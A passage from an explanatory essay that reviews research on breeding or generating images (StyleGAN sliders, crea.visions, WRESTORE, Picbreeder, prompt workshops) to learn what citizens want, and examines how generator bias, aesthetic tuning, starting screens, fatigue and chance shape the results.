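The researchers then applied the sliders to faces from StyleGAN, a GAN trained on photographs from Flickr. Its latent space was too large to explore one number at a time, so they used ten directions that captured the main differences between faces. At each step, five people set the same slider to make the face look more attractive, fun, intelligent, serious, trustworthy or youthful, and the computer averaged their answers. In total, 293 people made the faces and 179 others rated them. One pass through all ten sliders was enough to produce faces that clearly fitted the words.

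This is good evidence that people can convey an idea to strangers by choosing among images from a modern generator. But the faces also reflected the generator's training pictures, which probably helps explain why so many were white and why some words were linked to one gender. Harrison and colleagues advise treating such results as exploratory and confirming them with experiments that don't use the generator. They also warn that a face people find trustworthy reflects a stereotype, not who deserves trust.

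A single person can complete a whole chain, or a different person can take each step. A one-person chain reflects that person's idea, though she may change her mind as she keeps seeing similar examples. This is less of a problem in a many-person chain, because nobody sees the same chain twice, but the result reflects only what the group has in common. Harrison and colleagues compared the two methods by asking people to make a recording of a neutral sentence sound angry, happy or sad, using sliders for features such as speed and pitch. The results were much the same whether 110 people worked alone or 57 took turns.

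A city shouldn't expect the same agreement about AI. The participants were all in the United States and probably had similar ideas of how an angry voice sounds. The theory treats differences between people in a many-person chain as noise, but if half the residents wanted robots in the street and half didn't, their disagreement would be one of the main things the city needed to learn.

### Averaging noisy faces

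Reverse correlation is an older and simpler way to picture what people have in mind. In a common version, a computer covers one ordinary face with random specks of light and dark. It shows a person two copies with different specks, and the person picks the one that looks, for example, more trustworthy. After several hundred choices, the computer averages the specks from the chosen pictures and adds the average to the original face.

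If the brightness of some spot had no effect on the choices, light and dark specks there will roughly cancel out in the average. If the person tended to choose faces with darker eyebrows, the average will be darker at the eyebrows. Earlier choices don't affect which pictures appear next, as they do in image breeding. This keeps the procedure from repeatedly reinforcing an accidental first choice, but it wastes many choices on pictures that look nothing like the person's idea. Harrison and colleagues cite earlier work in which MCMCP did better.

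Researchers often use reverse correlation in two phases. They first average the choices of each group, such as conservatives and liberals, to get one face per group, and then ask new people to rate the two faces. The psychologist Jeremy Cone and colleagues found that this two-phase method raises the rate of false positives, or reported differences that don't exist.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the two groups have exactly the same idea of a trustworthy face. Their average faces will still differ slightly, because the specks and some of the choices were random. Suppose this chance difference is typically 0.2 points on the rating scale, and that judges' opinions of it vary by about one point. An ordinary statistical test should give a false positive 5 per cent of the time. If it treats the judges as the whole sample, it will give one about 17 per cent of the time with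 25 judges, 38 per cent with 100 and 63 per cent with 400. The rate rises because more judges make the test better at detecting the chance difference.

The lighting study had a similar weakness because it had 33 judges but only eight makers. A city would repeat the mistake if it made one average picture for each district and asked hundreds of people to compare them. It could avoid this by having judges rate every resident's picture separately and testing whether the differences between districts are large compared with those between residents. A control run with random picks would also show how far two groups' pictures can drift apart when nobody has a preference.

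### What a question about AI's future lacks

The successful tasks had something outside the picture that could show when the result was wrong:

| Task | What the person aims at | What can show a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Composite of a suspect | One remembered face | People who know him can't name him |
| Implant fitting | Clear speech | The wearer mishears words |
| Trustworthy face | A word the researcher supplied | Other people give it low ratings |
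| Happy or sad lighting | A mood the researcher supplied | Judges don't see the mood, but nothing checks the person's emotional range |
| Future with AI | Whatever the resident values | No agreed test |

The witness was trying to match a face that existed before she began picking and that her picks could not change. A resident, however, may start with no particular future in mind, and if Fischhoff and colleagues are right, she may form her preference while picking images.

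A face also contains everything people need to identify it, but a picture of a clinic can't show a right to appeal. Even if the resident cares most about that right, her picks can't express it unless the generator happens to add a sign.

Harrison and colleagues asked for one quality at a time, so other people could judge whether a face had it. "A future with AI that you would want to live in" combines work, health, privacy, companionship and many other things. A judge could confirm that the final picture looks pleasant, but the resident might have found it pleasant for reasons unrelated to AI.

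The resident could say whether her picture is right, but the ratings people gave their own EvoFIT composites were a poor guide to which ones others would recognise. Anyone who knew the suspect could spot a bad composite without asking the witness, but an official can't tell by looking at "Home by five" whether it misses what the resident values.

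## What happened when citizens made images of the future?

An official looking at "Home by five" might at least be able to tell whether the resident hoped for that future or feared it. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark tested this with pictures that members of the public had made in an online game, crea.blender SDG. They launched the game in December 2020 with Artbreeder and AI for Good, a United Nations platform. "SDG" refers to the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that the United Nations set in 2015. The game later became crea.visions. Its players made pictures about climate change and the future of cities, not about AI.

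### Blending pictures with sliders

The game grew out of crea.blender, which the same group built to study creativity. Players saw three to six source images, each with a slider that set how much it contributed to a new image. The computer combined the latent vectors of the source images in those proportions and generated the new image from the result.

Rafner, Philipsen and colleagues (2020) watched eight people from their own institution play *crea.blender*. When the players had to recreate a target image, they got steadily closer to it, and nobody made more than two bad moves before correcting course. Their average sense of control rose from 2 to 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, which is only the midpoint.

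The slider records also showed what the players were trying to do. When they had a target, 78 per cent of their images came from small slider changes, but when they had to make as many different creatures as possible, 79 per cent came from larger ones. A city could use such records to see whether a resident was working towards a particular image or just exploring.

In crea.blender SDG, each source image had two sliders. "Content" controlled large features, such as the position of hills and buildings, and "style" controlled texture, colour and fine detail. For example, a player could combine the content of a lake with the style of a burning forest to get a lake in smoky reds. The game showed four source images at a time, and players could swap any of them for another from a pool of 102 landscapes. The computer added no mutations, so the same settings always gave the same picture.

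There are about 4.2 million ways to choose four images from 102. If each of the eight sliders has only ten positions that make a visible difference, players could make over 400 trillion pictures. Choosing one of them conveys at most about 49 bits of information, close to the 55 bits in the resident's session.

The researchers left people out of the source images because they didn't want players to associate utopia or dystopia with anyone's appearance. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could have made "Home by five", which shows people eating together.

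### Could strangers tell hope from fear?

Players imagined the world 50 years from now and labelled each picture they saved as utopian or dystopian. In *Utopian or Dystopian?*, Rafner, Langsford and colleagues (2021) then asked other people to guess the labels from the pictures alone. Players had labelled 860 of the 1,516 pictures utopian and 620 dystopian. A technical fault had lost the other 36 labels.

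The researchers recruited 24 raters but analysed ratings only from the eight who had judged more than 100 pictures. Three of the eight had judged every picture. The raters knew about the project but had not seen the pictures or the makers' labels before.

To measure how well the raters agreed, the researchers used kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

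Here *P* is how often two raters agree, averaged over all pairs of raters, and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The three raters who judged every picture had a kappa of 0.25. If they used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and they would have agreed about 62.5 per cent of the time. Counting the maker as another rater lowered kappa to 0.20, or 60 per cent agreement on the same assumption. With so many pictures, chance is very unlikely to explain either result, but the agreement is weak.

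Individual raters matched the maker's label for only 52 to 65 per cent of pictures. Answering "utopian" every time would have matched about 58 per cent. Random guessing, which would have matched about 50 per cent, is a slightly fairer comparison because the raters didn't know that utopias were more common.

All the raters and the maker agreed on 367 pictures. Rafner and colleagues argue from this that many pictures were readable, though they did not expect all of them to be. If three raters and a maker each tossed a coin, all four would agree one time in eight, which gives about 189 pictures. The researchers think this estimate of chance agreement is too high, since the average picture had 4.3 raters and larger groups are less likely to agree by luck.

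But people don't choose "utopian" half the time. If everyone chose it independently 58 per cent of the time, as the makers did, four people would agree on about 219 pictures by chance. If the raters chose it 70 per cent of the time, the figure would be about 319. The paper doesn't report how often the raters chose each label, so it is hard to say how far 367 exceeds chance. Kappa already corrects for people choosing one label more often than the other, and it was still above zero, so chance doesn't explain all of the agreement.

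Even when the raters all agreed, they could be wrong about what the maker meant. They were unanimous about 539 pictures, but the maker's label matched theirs for only 367. Even if all 36 pictures with lost labels were among the other 172, the maker had meant the opposite in at least 27 per cent of the unanimous cases that could be checked. A panel of officials could therefore agree about a resident's picture and still misunderstand her.

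Raters agreed with makers more about groups of pictures than about single pictures. The researchers sorted the pictures into clusters by source images and slider settings, and 59 clusters contained work by at least five people. Across clusters, the share of pictures that makers called utopian correlated at 0.61 with the share that raters called utopian. Mistakes about single pictures partly cancel out in a group, so a city might learn more from a few hundred pictures than from studying one closely.

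The raters also named what had mattered most in each judgement, which was colour in 50 per cent of cases, a motif such as a river or building in 29 per cent, and style in 21 per cent. This supports the worry that a person's taste in light and colour can be mistaken for a view about the future. Colour may have mattered so much because all the source images were landscapes, which left fewer distinctive objects to notice. The raters agreed very little about which feature had mattered most (a kappa of 0.12), so a city couldn't simply correct for colour.

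In 2023 Rafner and colleagues told the OECD that viewers can recognise what the makers intended. This is true of some individual pictures and, to a fair degree, of groups of pictures. But the raters only had to choose between two labels that the researchers gave them. An official would instead have to work out which feature of a future somebody wanted, and why.

### From the internet to the streets of Venice

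The game went through four versions in just over two years, and later ones asked players for words as well as pictures. Rafner and colleagues give these figures:

| Version | People | Images made | Images submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, December 2020 to March 2021 | 580 sessions | 8,475 | 1,624 |
| Climate summit in Middelfart, Denmark, September 2021 | Over 500 | 11,596 | 237 |
| Venice, 2022 | – | 4,668 | 235 |
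| Paris, January 2023 | About 100 | – | 34 |

Online players submitted about one image in five, compared with one in 49 at the climate summit. Summit participants were asked for a title, a description and ratings on several scales, such as natural or man-made. The summit version also offered a prize of 10,000 Danish kroner. Most of its participants were school pupils who worked in teams during lessons.

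People at the summit made an average of 43 images before submitting one, with a range from 0 to 272. Rafner and colleagues take this as a sign that the submissions were thoughtful. But some players may have made many images because they couldn't get what they wanted. They complained that they couldn't return to earlier images, and they found it hard to tell how much of the range of possible images they had seen. People needed at least 20 minutes and a shaded place to sit to make a careful submission.

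The prize makes it harder to treat the summit pictures as evidence of the teams' values. A jury judged the pictures on novelty and fit with the theme, and titles and captions played a crucial part. Teams that wanted to win had a reason to make something striking, whether or not it showed the future they wanted.

The researchers also compared makers' ratings of their pictures, on a scale from dystopian to utopian, with software's scores of how positive the captions were. The two had a correlation of 0.24, so either one accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Rafner and colleagues see this as evidence that both reflected players' intentions. The link is real but weak, perhaps partly because software can misjudge a caption such as "No more traffic jams", which describes something good in negative words.

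### Sixteen neighbours on the screen

In Venice, local partners wanted pictures that people would recognise as their city, so the researchers retrained the generator on 5,026 images, including 1,855 photographs of Venice that the partners had collected. They set up laptops in the streets and invited residents and tourists to make pictures of the city's future. Many Venetians over 60 who said they used little technology liked the game. A marketing student said the result was "not just an image in your mind, but something you can see".

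This version also came closest to the library session. In an optional "advanced mode", 16 images appeared around the current one, each made with slightly different slider settings. Clicking on one made it the current image, so players could explore the possibilities by choosing images, without thinking about sliders.

Rafner and colleagues removed this mode before the Paris version because further testing suggested that it confused people and added little. The extra images also cut the number of players a server could support at once from about 50 to about three. But the researchers also write that many participants found the mode useful. Its 16 images shared the screen with four source images and eight sliders, so a screen with only nine pictures might be much less confusing. The researchers used something similar in a companion app for Paris, where people moved through a gallery of ready-made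 images towards features they liked.

The Paris workshops focused more on solving a local problem than on imagining a distant future. Participants first named a problem and marked it on a map. They made a picture of it with the sliders, refined the picture by typing prompts into a second image generator, and gave it a title. Then they thought of solutions and looked for organisations that could help. The researchers had planned this process with 19 Parisians in two earlier workshops. Participants said the tools helped them explore and refine their ideas, but they disliked switching between three programs and had trouble writing prompts.

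After four versions, Rafner and colleagues concluded that the images "could not stand alone". From the second version on, they had added titles and short narratives, which they describe as often compelling, emotional and artistic. One picture from Paris shows, according to its caption, "a new way to move in a city" that avoids roads full of vehicles.

This is a serious problem for the idea that images add validity, because most of the information may come from the captions. But making the picture may have helped people write a better caption than they would have on a blank form. None of the four versions included a group that wrote about the future without making pictures, so nobody knows which is true.

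### What Aarhus got from 898 pictures

In 2023 the project worked directly with the city government of Aarhus, which had listed seven "wicked problems", meaning problems with no clear or agreed solution. The researchers asked people to make pictures about these problems, using typed prompts instead of the earlier blending method. They held 14 workshops in four schools and two events for the public.

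Rafner's slides from February 2025, which the university published in one file with Zhang's *Achieving a new European Energy Awareness* (2025), list 898 submissions. Makers tagged 145 with climate change, 96 with sustainable growth and 89 with young people's well-being, but only 25 with the labour shortage and 21 with the crisis of democratic confidence. The seven topics together account for 485 submissions, so nearly half were tagged with none of the seven.

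These counts come from a tag that people chose from the city's own list, so a one-question survey could have produced the same ranking. The ranking is also weak evidence of the city's priorities, because so many of the makers were schoolchildren, who have little reason to worry about a labour shortage.

The researchers wanted the pictures to connect the public with government, according to Aarhus University's *Visual human-AI partnerships for civic action*. They showed some in the town hall and in Dokk1, the city's main library. On the project's website, the city's head of innovation praises the game as a way to invite citizens into an open conversation about values. A consultant in the city's climate secretariat also says there that she is very happy with the result, but neither of them names a decision that the pictures changed.

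The researchers told the OECD that the game had been an "immense success" with everyone involved, but that they still needed evidence of lasting civic engagement and concrete suggestions, as well as formal support from governing bodies. SHAPE, the Aarhus research centre that funded the pilot, states that earlier versions "lacked depth and feasibility" because the people who could act on the ideas weren't there, and that the Aarhus pilot only partly solved this. Rafner's slides still listed how to have a lasting impact as one of the key questions.

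The website also has an example from the municipality of Ringkøbing-Skjern, where a partner wanted to persuade shop owners to pay for Christmas decorations. The suggested approach was to show them images of what they were missing. This is a reasonable use of an image generator, but the partner already knew what they wanted and used the pictures to persuade others. A city could easily do the same with a few attractive pictures from a consultation on AI.

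### Farm plans that people could rate

Interactive evolution has also produced plans that people could carry out. WRESTORE is a web tool for planning conservation in a watershed, the land that drains into one stream or river. *A web-based software tool for participatory optimization of conservation practices in watersheds* (Babbar-Sebens, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2015) describes how a community could use it. Its developers tried it on Eagle Creek, a farming area near Indianapolis with polluted run-off and increasingly frequent floods.

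In the Eagle Creek test, each plan covered 108 areas. For each one, it specified whether farmers should plant cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests, and how wide a strip of plants they should leave to filter run-off. These 216 values were the plan's genes. A simulation then estimated how much the plan would reduce floods, sediment and nitrates, and what it would cost.

The user looked at maps and charts for 20 plans at a time and rated each one "I like it", "Neutral" or "I do not like it". The computer then bred new plans, treating the user's rating as a fifth goal alongside the four it calculated. Unlike the resident in the library, the user therefore only partly controlled which plans were selected.

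*Interactive genetic algorithm for user-centered design of distributed conservation practices* (Piemonti, Babbar-Sebens and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which 20 people each judged at least 260 plans. Only six were real stakeholders, such as agency staff and people from the watershed. Two more stakeholders attended but did not complete the task correctly. The other 14 participants were students and other volunteers with a background in science or engineering, who stood in for residents. The researchers also told everyone whether to judge the plans for the whole watershed or for a particular group of areas, so they assigned some of the interests behind the judgments.

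Fifty-five per cent of participants gave "I like it" more often than either of the other ratings, but the figures on the screen may have influenced them. Seven of the volunteers saw the simulation's normal estimates. The other seven, and all the stakeholders, saw benefits that the researchers had secretly inflated by adding wetlands to the simulation. On average, people who saw the normal figures disliked more plans than they liked, while both groups who saw inflated figures liked more than they disliked. The groups are too small to prove anything, as the researchers acknowledge, but the result is plausible. It would be alarming if residents' ratings of a city plan depended on a simulation they couldn't check.

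WRESTORE's great advantage over bred pictures is that an official can look up the cost and expected effect on floods of every plan somebody likes. For one participant who judged the whole watershed, the liked and disliked plans formed clearly separate clusters, and cost seemed to be what separated them. This pattern could be seen without interpreting a picture or reading a caption. A resident's pictures of AI have no such figures unless the city decides in advance what to measure.

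The tool also recorded how people reached their ratings. One volunteer liked most of the plans but used only 14 per cent of their clicks to get information, and became less confident over time. Piemonti and colleagues doubt that these ratings were reliable. A city could keep similar records to spot people who tap without looking.

But the researchers also suggest giving less weight to people whose favourite plans are far from the ones a computer finds best without human help. They think such people could be inexperienced or even malicious. Discounting their views would defeat the purpose of asking, since a farmer may reject an efficient plan because of something about her land that the formula leaves out. The tool's developers had included the ratings to capture reasons like hers.

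The stakeholders used WRESTORE at a training workshop, but Piemonti and colleagues do not report that anyone adopted a plan. *Interactive Watershed Optimization in the Presence of Spatially-varying and Uncertain Stakeholder Preferences* describes a related test at Eagle Creek that reached fairly high consensus, and treats this as a sign that stakeholders would probably adopt the results. But those stakeholders were simulated and, unlike real farmers, had no land to lose to a wetland.

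### Typing instead of picking

Recent planning workshops have mostly asked people to describe to an image generator what they want. In the workshop on public spaces in Montréal, 14 citizens spent about three hours typing prompts into a platform called WeDesign and discussing the results. They worked on five kinds of place, from suburban parks to downtown plazas. Mushkani and colleagues contacted over 100 organisations to recruit the citizens, who included wheelchair users, older people, and members of racial and religious minorities.

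Participants could only partly control the images with words. A group that asked for "wheelchair-friendly benches" got wheelchairs scattered around the scene. The generator rarely adjusted the slope of a ramp or left enough room beside a bench, as a wheelchair user would need. French speakers often typed in English because it gave better pictures, and some used simpler words than they would have liked.

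The pictures also gave people new ideas. Sometimes a wooden bench appeared although nobody had mentioned wood, and participants then added "wooden bench" to their next prompt. The idea may have come from the generator, but with typed prompts an official can at least see that the bench appeared in a picture before anybody asked for it.

Participants and planning experts asked for some features that would bring the platform closer to image breeding. They wanted sliders for priorities such as accessibility and heritage, a way for groups to vote on pictures, and a brush for correcting one part of a picture without changing the rest. So people who can describe what they want may still find it useful to choose and adjust pictures. The brush would also let the resident in the library correct part of a street instead of having to accept or reject all of it.

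No design depended on the workshop. Mushkani and colleagues told participants that the pictures were conceptual and not binding, and the urban professionals in the groups commented on feasibility but did not produce a final plan. In a separate interview, one expert warned that "an infinity of images can create expectations too high". A picture of a park does not show the budgets, zoning rules and politics that decide what a city builds.

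Workshops in Turku, Finland, got a little closer to the people who make plans. Fonseca's *Planning green neighborhoods with local community and artificial intelligence* describes how residents of two neighbourhoods used an image generator between March and June 2025 to add greenery to photographs of places near their homes. They chose their favourites from each set of pictures, and some compared using the image generator to playing a video game. It was hard to find people willing to spend two and a half hours of an evening at a workshop.

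When a picture came out badly, some participants were disappointed, and others excused it with remarks such as "That's what AI is like". A facilitator who hears such a remark can ask what the person had wanted instead, but this isn't possible when people use a tablet in a library without a facilitator.

Afterwards, the organisers brought together Turku's planners, ecologists and maintenance staff to discuss how to turn the pictures into real changes. This is more than most such projects do, though Fonseca doesn't mention a change to any plan. *From Fake Perfects to Conversational Imperfects* (Guridi et al., 2024) examines similar tools for park design in Los Angeles and points to asymmetries between designers and the people they consult. Professionals still decide what to do with the pictures residents make.

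### Has anyone asked about AI this way?

As of December 2026, no public body seems to have consulted people about AI by breeding images, but a few projects have combined some elements of this approach.

At a public workshop in London in 2023, artists, technology experts and members of the public made new images of AI. One of the workshop's aims was to help Londoners think about the kind of AI they want, according to AIhub's *Co-creating better images of AI* (2023). *The Bigger Picture Exhibition*, by Clarke, Flanagan and Sheridan, describes similar public activities in Ireland, which led to an exhibition with 1,200 visitors in Dublin and Cork. The organisers were frustrated with stock pictures of humanoid robots and glowing brains, which had little to do with the discussions they wanted to hold.

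These projects were mainly about how pictures should represent AI, not how a government should regulate it. But they point to a practical difficulty with image generators, which learn from existing pictures. A resident who asks for a picture of a future with AI may get the same robots and brains that the Irish organisers were trying to replace.

Other researchers have asked people about AI directly, without breeding pictures. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) reports on three workshops about people's visions and values for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for their users). The first two included students, priests, journalists and retired people. The third brought in government officials, companies and charities, and participants used a printed design workbook. This workshop had the mix of people that SHAPE found missing from the early versions of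 crea.visions.

The Royal Danish Academy has collected pictures on a larger scale. For an exhibition in 2025 and 2026, it invited visitors to describe how they imagined Denmark in the future. *AI Imaginaries Output* (Det Kongelige Akademi, 2026) presents more than 800 AI-generated images based on those descriptions, shown in Copenhagen from June to August 2026. The project was not a consultation, so no decision depended on the images. A ministry that wanted to know what the visitors hoped for could start by reading their descriptions.

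## What besides a person's values shapes the final image?

Unlike a written description, which starts with the person who writes it, a bred image starts with whatever the generator puts on the first screen. "Home by five" shows no machines, and an official may take that as the resident's view of AI. But the generator may rarely draw machines in evening streets, or the pictures without machines may have been prettier. The first nine images may have led to this result almost regardless of what she picked. She may also have stopped there because she was tired, or the result may have been luck.

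### The generator's stock of pictures

People who write about AI have complained for years about the pictures that illustrate it. Better Images of AI (2023), a non-profit collaboration that makes alternatives, argues that science-fiction pictures make it harder to understand the effects AI already has on society and the environment. Pictures of sentient robots also hide the people who develop the technology and are accountable for it. Cave and Dihal (2020) studied Google image search results and concluded that the more realistically human the machines look, the more Caucasian their features are.

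Some of these habits carry over to image generators. In spring 2024, van Es and Nguyen used two accounts to ask ChatGPT to draw itself (*Your friendly AI assistant*, 2024). Of the 50 pictures, 41 showed something humanlike, three showed a human brain, and only six showed an interface, a dashboard or a symbol. Almost a fifth included a brain with glowing networks, and blue and silver dominated. In *A vibe coding learning design to enhance EFL students' talking* (2025), one student who asked for "a representative picture of AI" got a hologram of a brain with an eye in the middle, and another got a humanoid robot.

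A chatbot's self-portrait is a different subject from a future with AI, and generators have changed since 2024. The pictures they learn from also vary. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) examined 818 images that six German print media had used with articles on AI, and found more human figures than robots. Getty Images' *From Humanoid to Human* reports that humanoids were popular in 2016, but that by 2021 data flows and holographic brains, mostly in blue and black, had replaced them. So a city can't know what its generator will draw without testing it.

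Asking image generators about the future brings in a different set of habits. In *AI images for dreaming or ghosting?*, Josie Chambers describes having students at Utrecht University generate a utopia and a dystopia for 2060, each built around a new technology. The utopias had sunny skies and glowing blue technology. Nearly a quarter of the images had no recognisable people in them, and 85 per cent of those with people showed only white people, although the class had discussed this bias. Many dystopias were almost the same picture with bad weather and broken machines. Chambers also cites Eryk Salvaggio, who asked a generator for the future as imagined in four historical eras and got much the same hovering cylinders and cityscapes each time.

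The features of the present that persist in a picture of the future can matter more than those that change. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes an image by the generator DALL-E of Iranian girls standing in front of their school in 2040, with more advanced technology but the political norms of the present. A language model may have expanded the prompt before DALL-E drew the image, so some of the assumptions could have come from that model. If a resident hoped for a change in who holds power, a generator like this might never show it to her.

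A vague instruction leaves more for the generator to fill in. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) tested two open generators with 150 images for every US state, every state capital and "USA". The images of cities were plausible, but those for "USA" showed a stereotyped metropolis. The instruction "A future with AI that you would want to live in" is at least as vague, so a resident who would rather live in a village may see only towers on her first screen.

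Some ideas have no obvious picture. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) examines what the generator Midjourney does with words it can't interpret. The researchers entered 130 prompts, including invented names, misspellings and words in Finnish and Tagalog, and sorted the resulting 520 pictures by eye. Ten pictures recurred across unrelated prompts, among them a woman with a bird in place of a hat. In an earlier trial, abstract phrases such as "absolute ownership" had also often produced these default images. A resident who types a similarly abstract phrase, such as "the right to appeal", or who types in a language the generator handles poorly, may get an attractive picture unrelated to her request.

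Repetition can make this worse. Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau linked an image generator and an image-describing program so that each worked from the other's output. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) reports that the pictures soon turned into atmospheric cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes, whatever the first prompt was. According to the abstract of their paper, this happened in all 700 runs, and 12 motifs dominated, including stormy lighthouses. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* adds that the researchers got the same pattern with four generators, four describing programs and longer prompts. Hintze thinks the pattern comes largely from the training data, because what millions of images have in common is what people like to photograph.

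Every picture in these loops was turned into a caption, which loses detail, so the finding applies most directly to systems that breed prompts. Nobody chose among the pictures either, and a person's choices might reduce the drift. But an official who receives forty pictures of green valleys should not conclude that forty residents want less technology until somebody has checked which pictures the generator drifts toward when nobody is choosing.

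Before inviting anyone, the city can run its instruction through the generator several hundred times and count the robots, people, trees and towers. These counts also help the city interpret residents' picks. Suppose a resident picks two images from nine, and neither shows a robot. If six of the nine show robots, someone picking at random would pick no robots only one time in 12. If only two show robots, that would happen 58 per cent of the time, so her picks are very weak evidence of what she thinks about robots.

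Changing the images people can choose from seems to reduce biased choices more than warning people about stereotypes. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* describes five experiments with 2,994 US adults, who made fewer biased choices when fewer of the generated images were stereotyped. Knowing about the problem did not by itself stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless. A city could balance the images on its first screens, or take some parent images from historical archives, as AIxDESIGN's *Archival Images of AI Playbook* (2024) does to find pictures other than glowing brains and walls of code. Whoever chooses those images will put their own idea of the future on every resident's screen, so the city should at least publish the set.

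### Beauty and polish

A balanced screen can still contain one picture that looks much better than the rest. In *How do people experience the images created by generative artificial intelligence?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and colleagues showed 20 people 20 images each from Stable Diffusion and interviewed them. The participants, who included designers, technologists and people who had never used AI, judged the images mainly by technical quality and by how clearly each showed its subject. They tended to find the images either prototypical or strange, and the strange ones often unsettled them.

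A resident may reject an image of a clinic because the nurse has six fingers, but her record will show only that she rejected a clinic. Rapp and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose a future, and people given that task might look harder at the content. However, the people who judged the players' pictures of utopia and dystopia most often went by colour, which suggests otherwise.

Developers also tune generators to make pictures people like. They collect people's choices between pairs of pictures and use them to train a reward model, a program that predicts which picture people will prefer. They can then adjust the generator until its pictures score higher. Simonen and colleagues describe two such efforts. Pick-a-Pic gathered over half a million human preferences. ImageReward used 137,000 comparisons by experts, and people consistently gave higher ratings to pictures from generators tuned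 with it.

This tuning is good for illustrators but awkward for a consultation, because it improves the look of a picture whatever it shows, even a street with a camera on every lamp post. Simonen and colleagues cite research in which people judged attractive designs to be more effective, regardless of how well they worked. People might likewise judge an attractive clinic to be fairer. The tuning also favours some people's tastes over others'. Meyer argues in *Platform Realism* that generated images lean towards the aesthetic values of white, Western, middle-class men. Residents who don't share those tastes will find fewer pictures they like.

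Pick-a-Pic's reward model, PickScore, ranks pictures by how much people will like them, and Simonen and colleagues report that it does so more accurately than people can. PickScore has no information about the person choosing, so if it can predict most of a resident's picks, those picks mainly reflect what people in general find attractive.

That makes a reward model useful for comparison. The city could show the resident ten pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair would have the same score, but only one would show machines. If machines made no difference to her, she would choose the picture without them eight or more times only about 5 per cent of the time. An easier check is to draw the same street four times, with and without machines, in both evening and midday light. If she prefers the evening pictures regardless of the machines, she was choosing based on the light.

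Both checks work only if an official already suspects that machines are what matters. Drawing everything as plain pencil sketches would remove some of the polish even if the official had no such suspicion, though people might then prefer the best-drawn sketch.

### The path from the first screen

Even with perfectly matched pictures, a resident can only reach images that descend from the ones she has seen. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, showed how much the route to an image can matter. They took five images that people had bred on Picbreeder without a common goal, added a simple one that the software had produced at random, and had a computer try to breed all six again. The computer used the same kind of genes and mutations as the website, but a formula, rather than a person, selected the images that looked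 most like the target. They ran this process 20 times for each target, with up to 30,000 rounds per run.

| Target | Rounds to the original | Successful runs out of 20 | Average rounds in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Picbreeder users saw 15 images a round, so they saw about 1,100 images in the 74 rounds between the first blob and the skull. The computer examined 150 images a round, or 4.5 million in each failed run.

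Woolley and Stanley attribute this to the images' ancestors. The skull descended from images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the images in the eye's first seven rounds looked nothing like an eye. People picked those ancestors because they liked them. A formula that rewards likeness to a skull rejects the doughnut and, with it, the line of images that led to the skull. A better measure of likeness would score the doughnut even lower. The formula itself was sound enough, since 19 of 20 runs succeeded when the computer already had the right network for the simple image and only had to set the strengths of its connections.

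No people took part in the experiment, and a person might notice promise in a doughnut that a formula misses. Woolley and Stanley still consider it virtually impossible to breed the skull again by hand, and note that users who came to Picbreeder with a fixed goal often got frustrated. The problem should be milder in a trained generator like the one Bontrager and colleagues' volunteers used to breed shoes towards a target.

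A resident who knows what she wants will pick whatever looks closest to it, and that may lead her away from it. If she has no target, she may breed something striking, but the result depends on which images happened to appear. If no image on the first few screens shows people gathered around something, the long table in "Home by five" may never appear, however much she values company.

The first screen also affects what people try to make. Chambers saw students get excited by their early images and then tinker with the details, making up stories to explain a picture they already had. The following year she had students read her criticism first, throw their initial images into a virtual bin and work out the consequences of their technology before generating more. Some pictures became more nuanced and showed less obvious bias, but the stories again drifted towards explaining the images.

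A more reliable remedy is to have each resident start several times from unrelated screens. If three different starts all lead her to an image of people eating together, no single first screen can explain it. The starts probably shaped the results more than she did if one run ends with a table, another with a forest and the third with a tram. A button that brings back earlier images would also help by letting her return to a branch she had abandoned too soon.

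### Fatigue

Three sessions take three times as long as one, and people get tired of judging pictures. Pei and Takagi call fatigue the main issue in research on interactive evolution, and say it limits designers to few images and few rounds. On Picbreeder, where people bred images for fun and could stop whenever they liked, half the sessions lasted no more than 11 rounds, according to Earle and colleagues. The average was 22 because a few people continued much longer, one of them for 765 rounds. Residents doing a favour for the council will probably stop sooner.

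A tired person may also keep tapping without looking properly. The final image then reflects both real choices and nearly random ones, and viewers can't tell which is which from the picture. To check for this, the city could show the second screen again near the end. Someone choosing two of the nine images at random would match both earlier picks only one time in 36, so a match suggests that the person is still choosing with care. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since the person's preference may have changed.

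Engineers have tried to reduce the user's work by training a model on her first ratings and using it to rate the later images. Because those first ratings provide little training data, Pei and Takagi describe storing models of earlier users and using the one whose ratings best match the new user's first few until her own model is ready.

That could be sensible for a hearing aid, but in a consultation it would put other people's preferences into her picture. Suppose a hundred earlier residents liked parks, and a newcomer's first two picks happen to resemble theirs. The computer would steer her towards parks, and the city would count her as another person who wanted parks.

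When two images look almost the same, people can't say which is better, so Pei and Takagi warn that there may be no single best result. The image a resident keeps from her last screen could easily be one of four or five she would have liked equally well. It would be safer to accept short sessions and get more from each round by showing clearly different pictures and letting people take a break or come back another day.

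### Chance

A picture can also change a great deal when nobody chooses. Suppose an image's genes are a latent vector of 512 numbers. In each of ten rounds, the computer makes nine children from one parent by adding a random amount, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.3, to each number. It then picks one child at random as the next parent.

1. Each child lies about 0.3 × √512, or 6.8 units, from its parent.
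2. With so many numbers, random steps are almost at right angles to one another, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the total distance. After ten rounds the image is about 6.8 × √10, or 21 units, from where it started.
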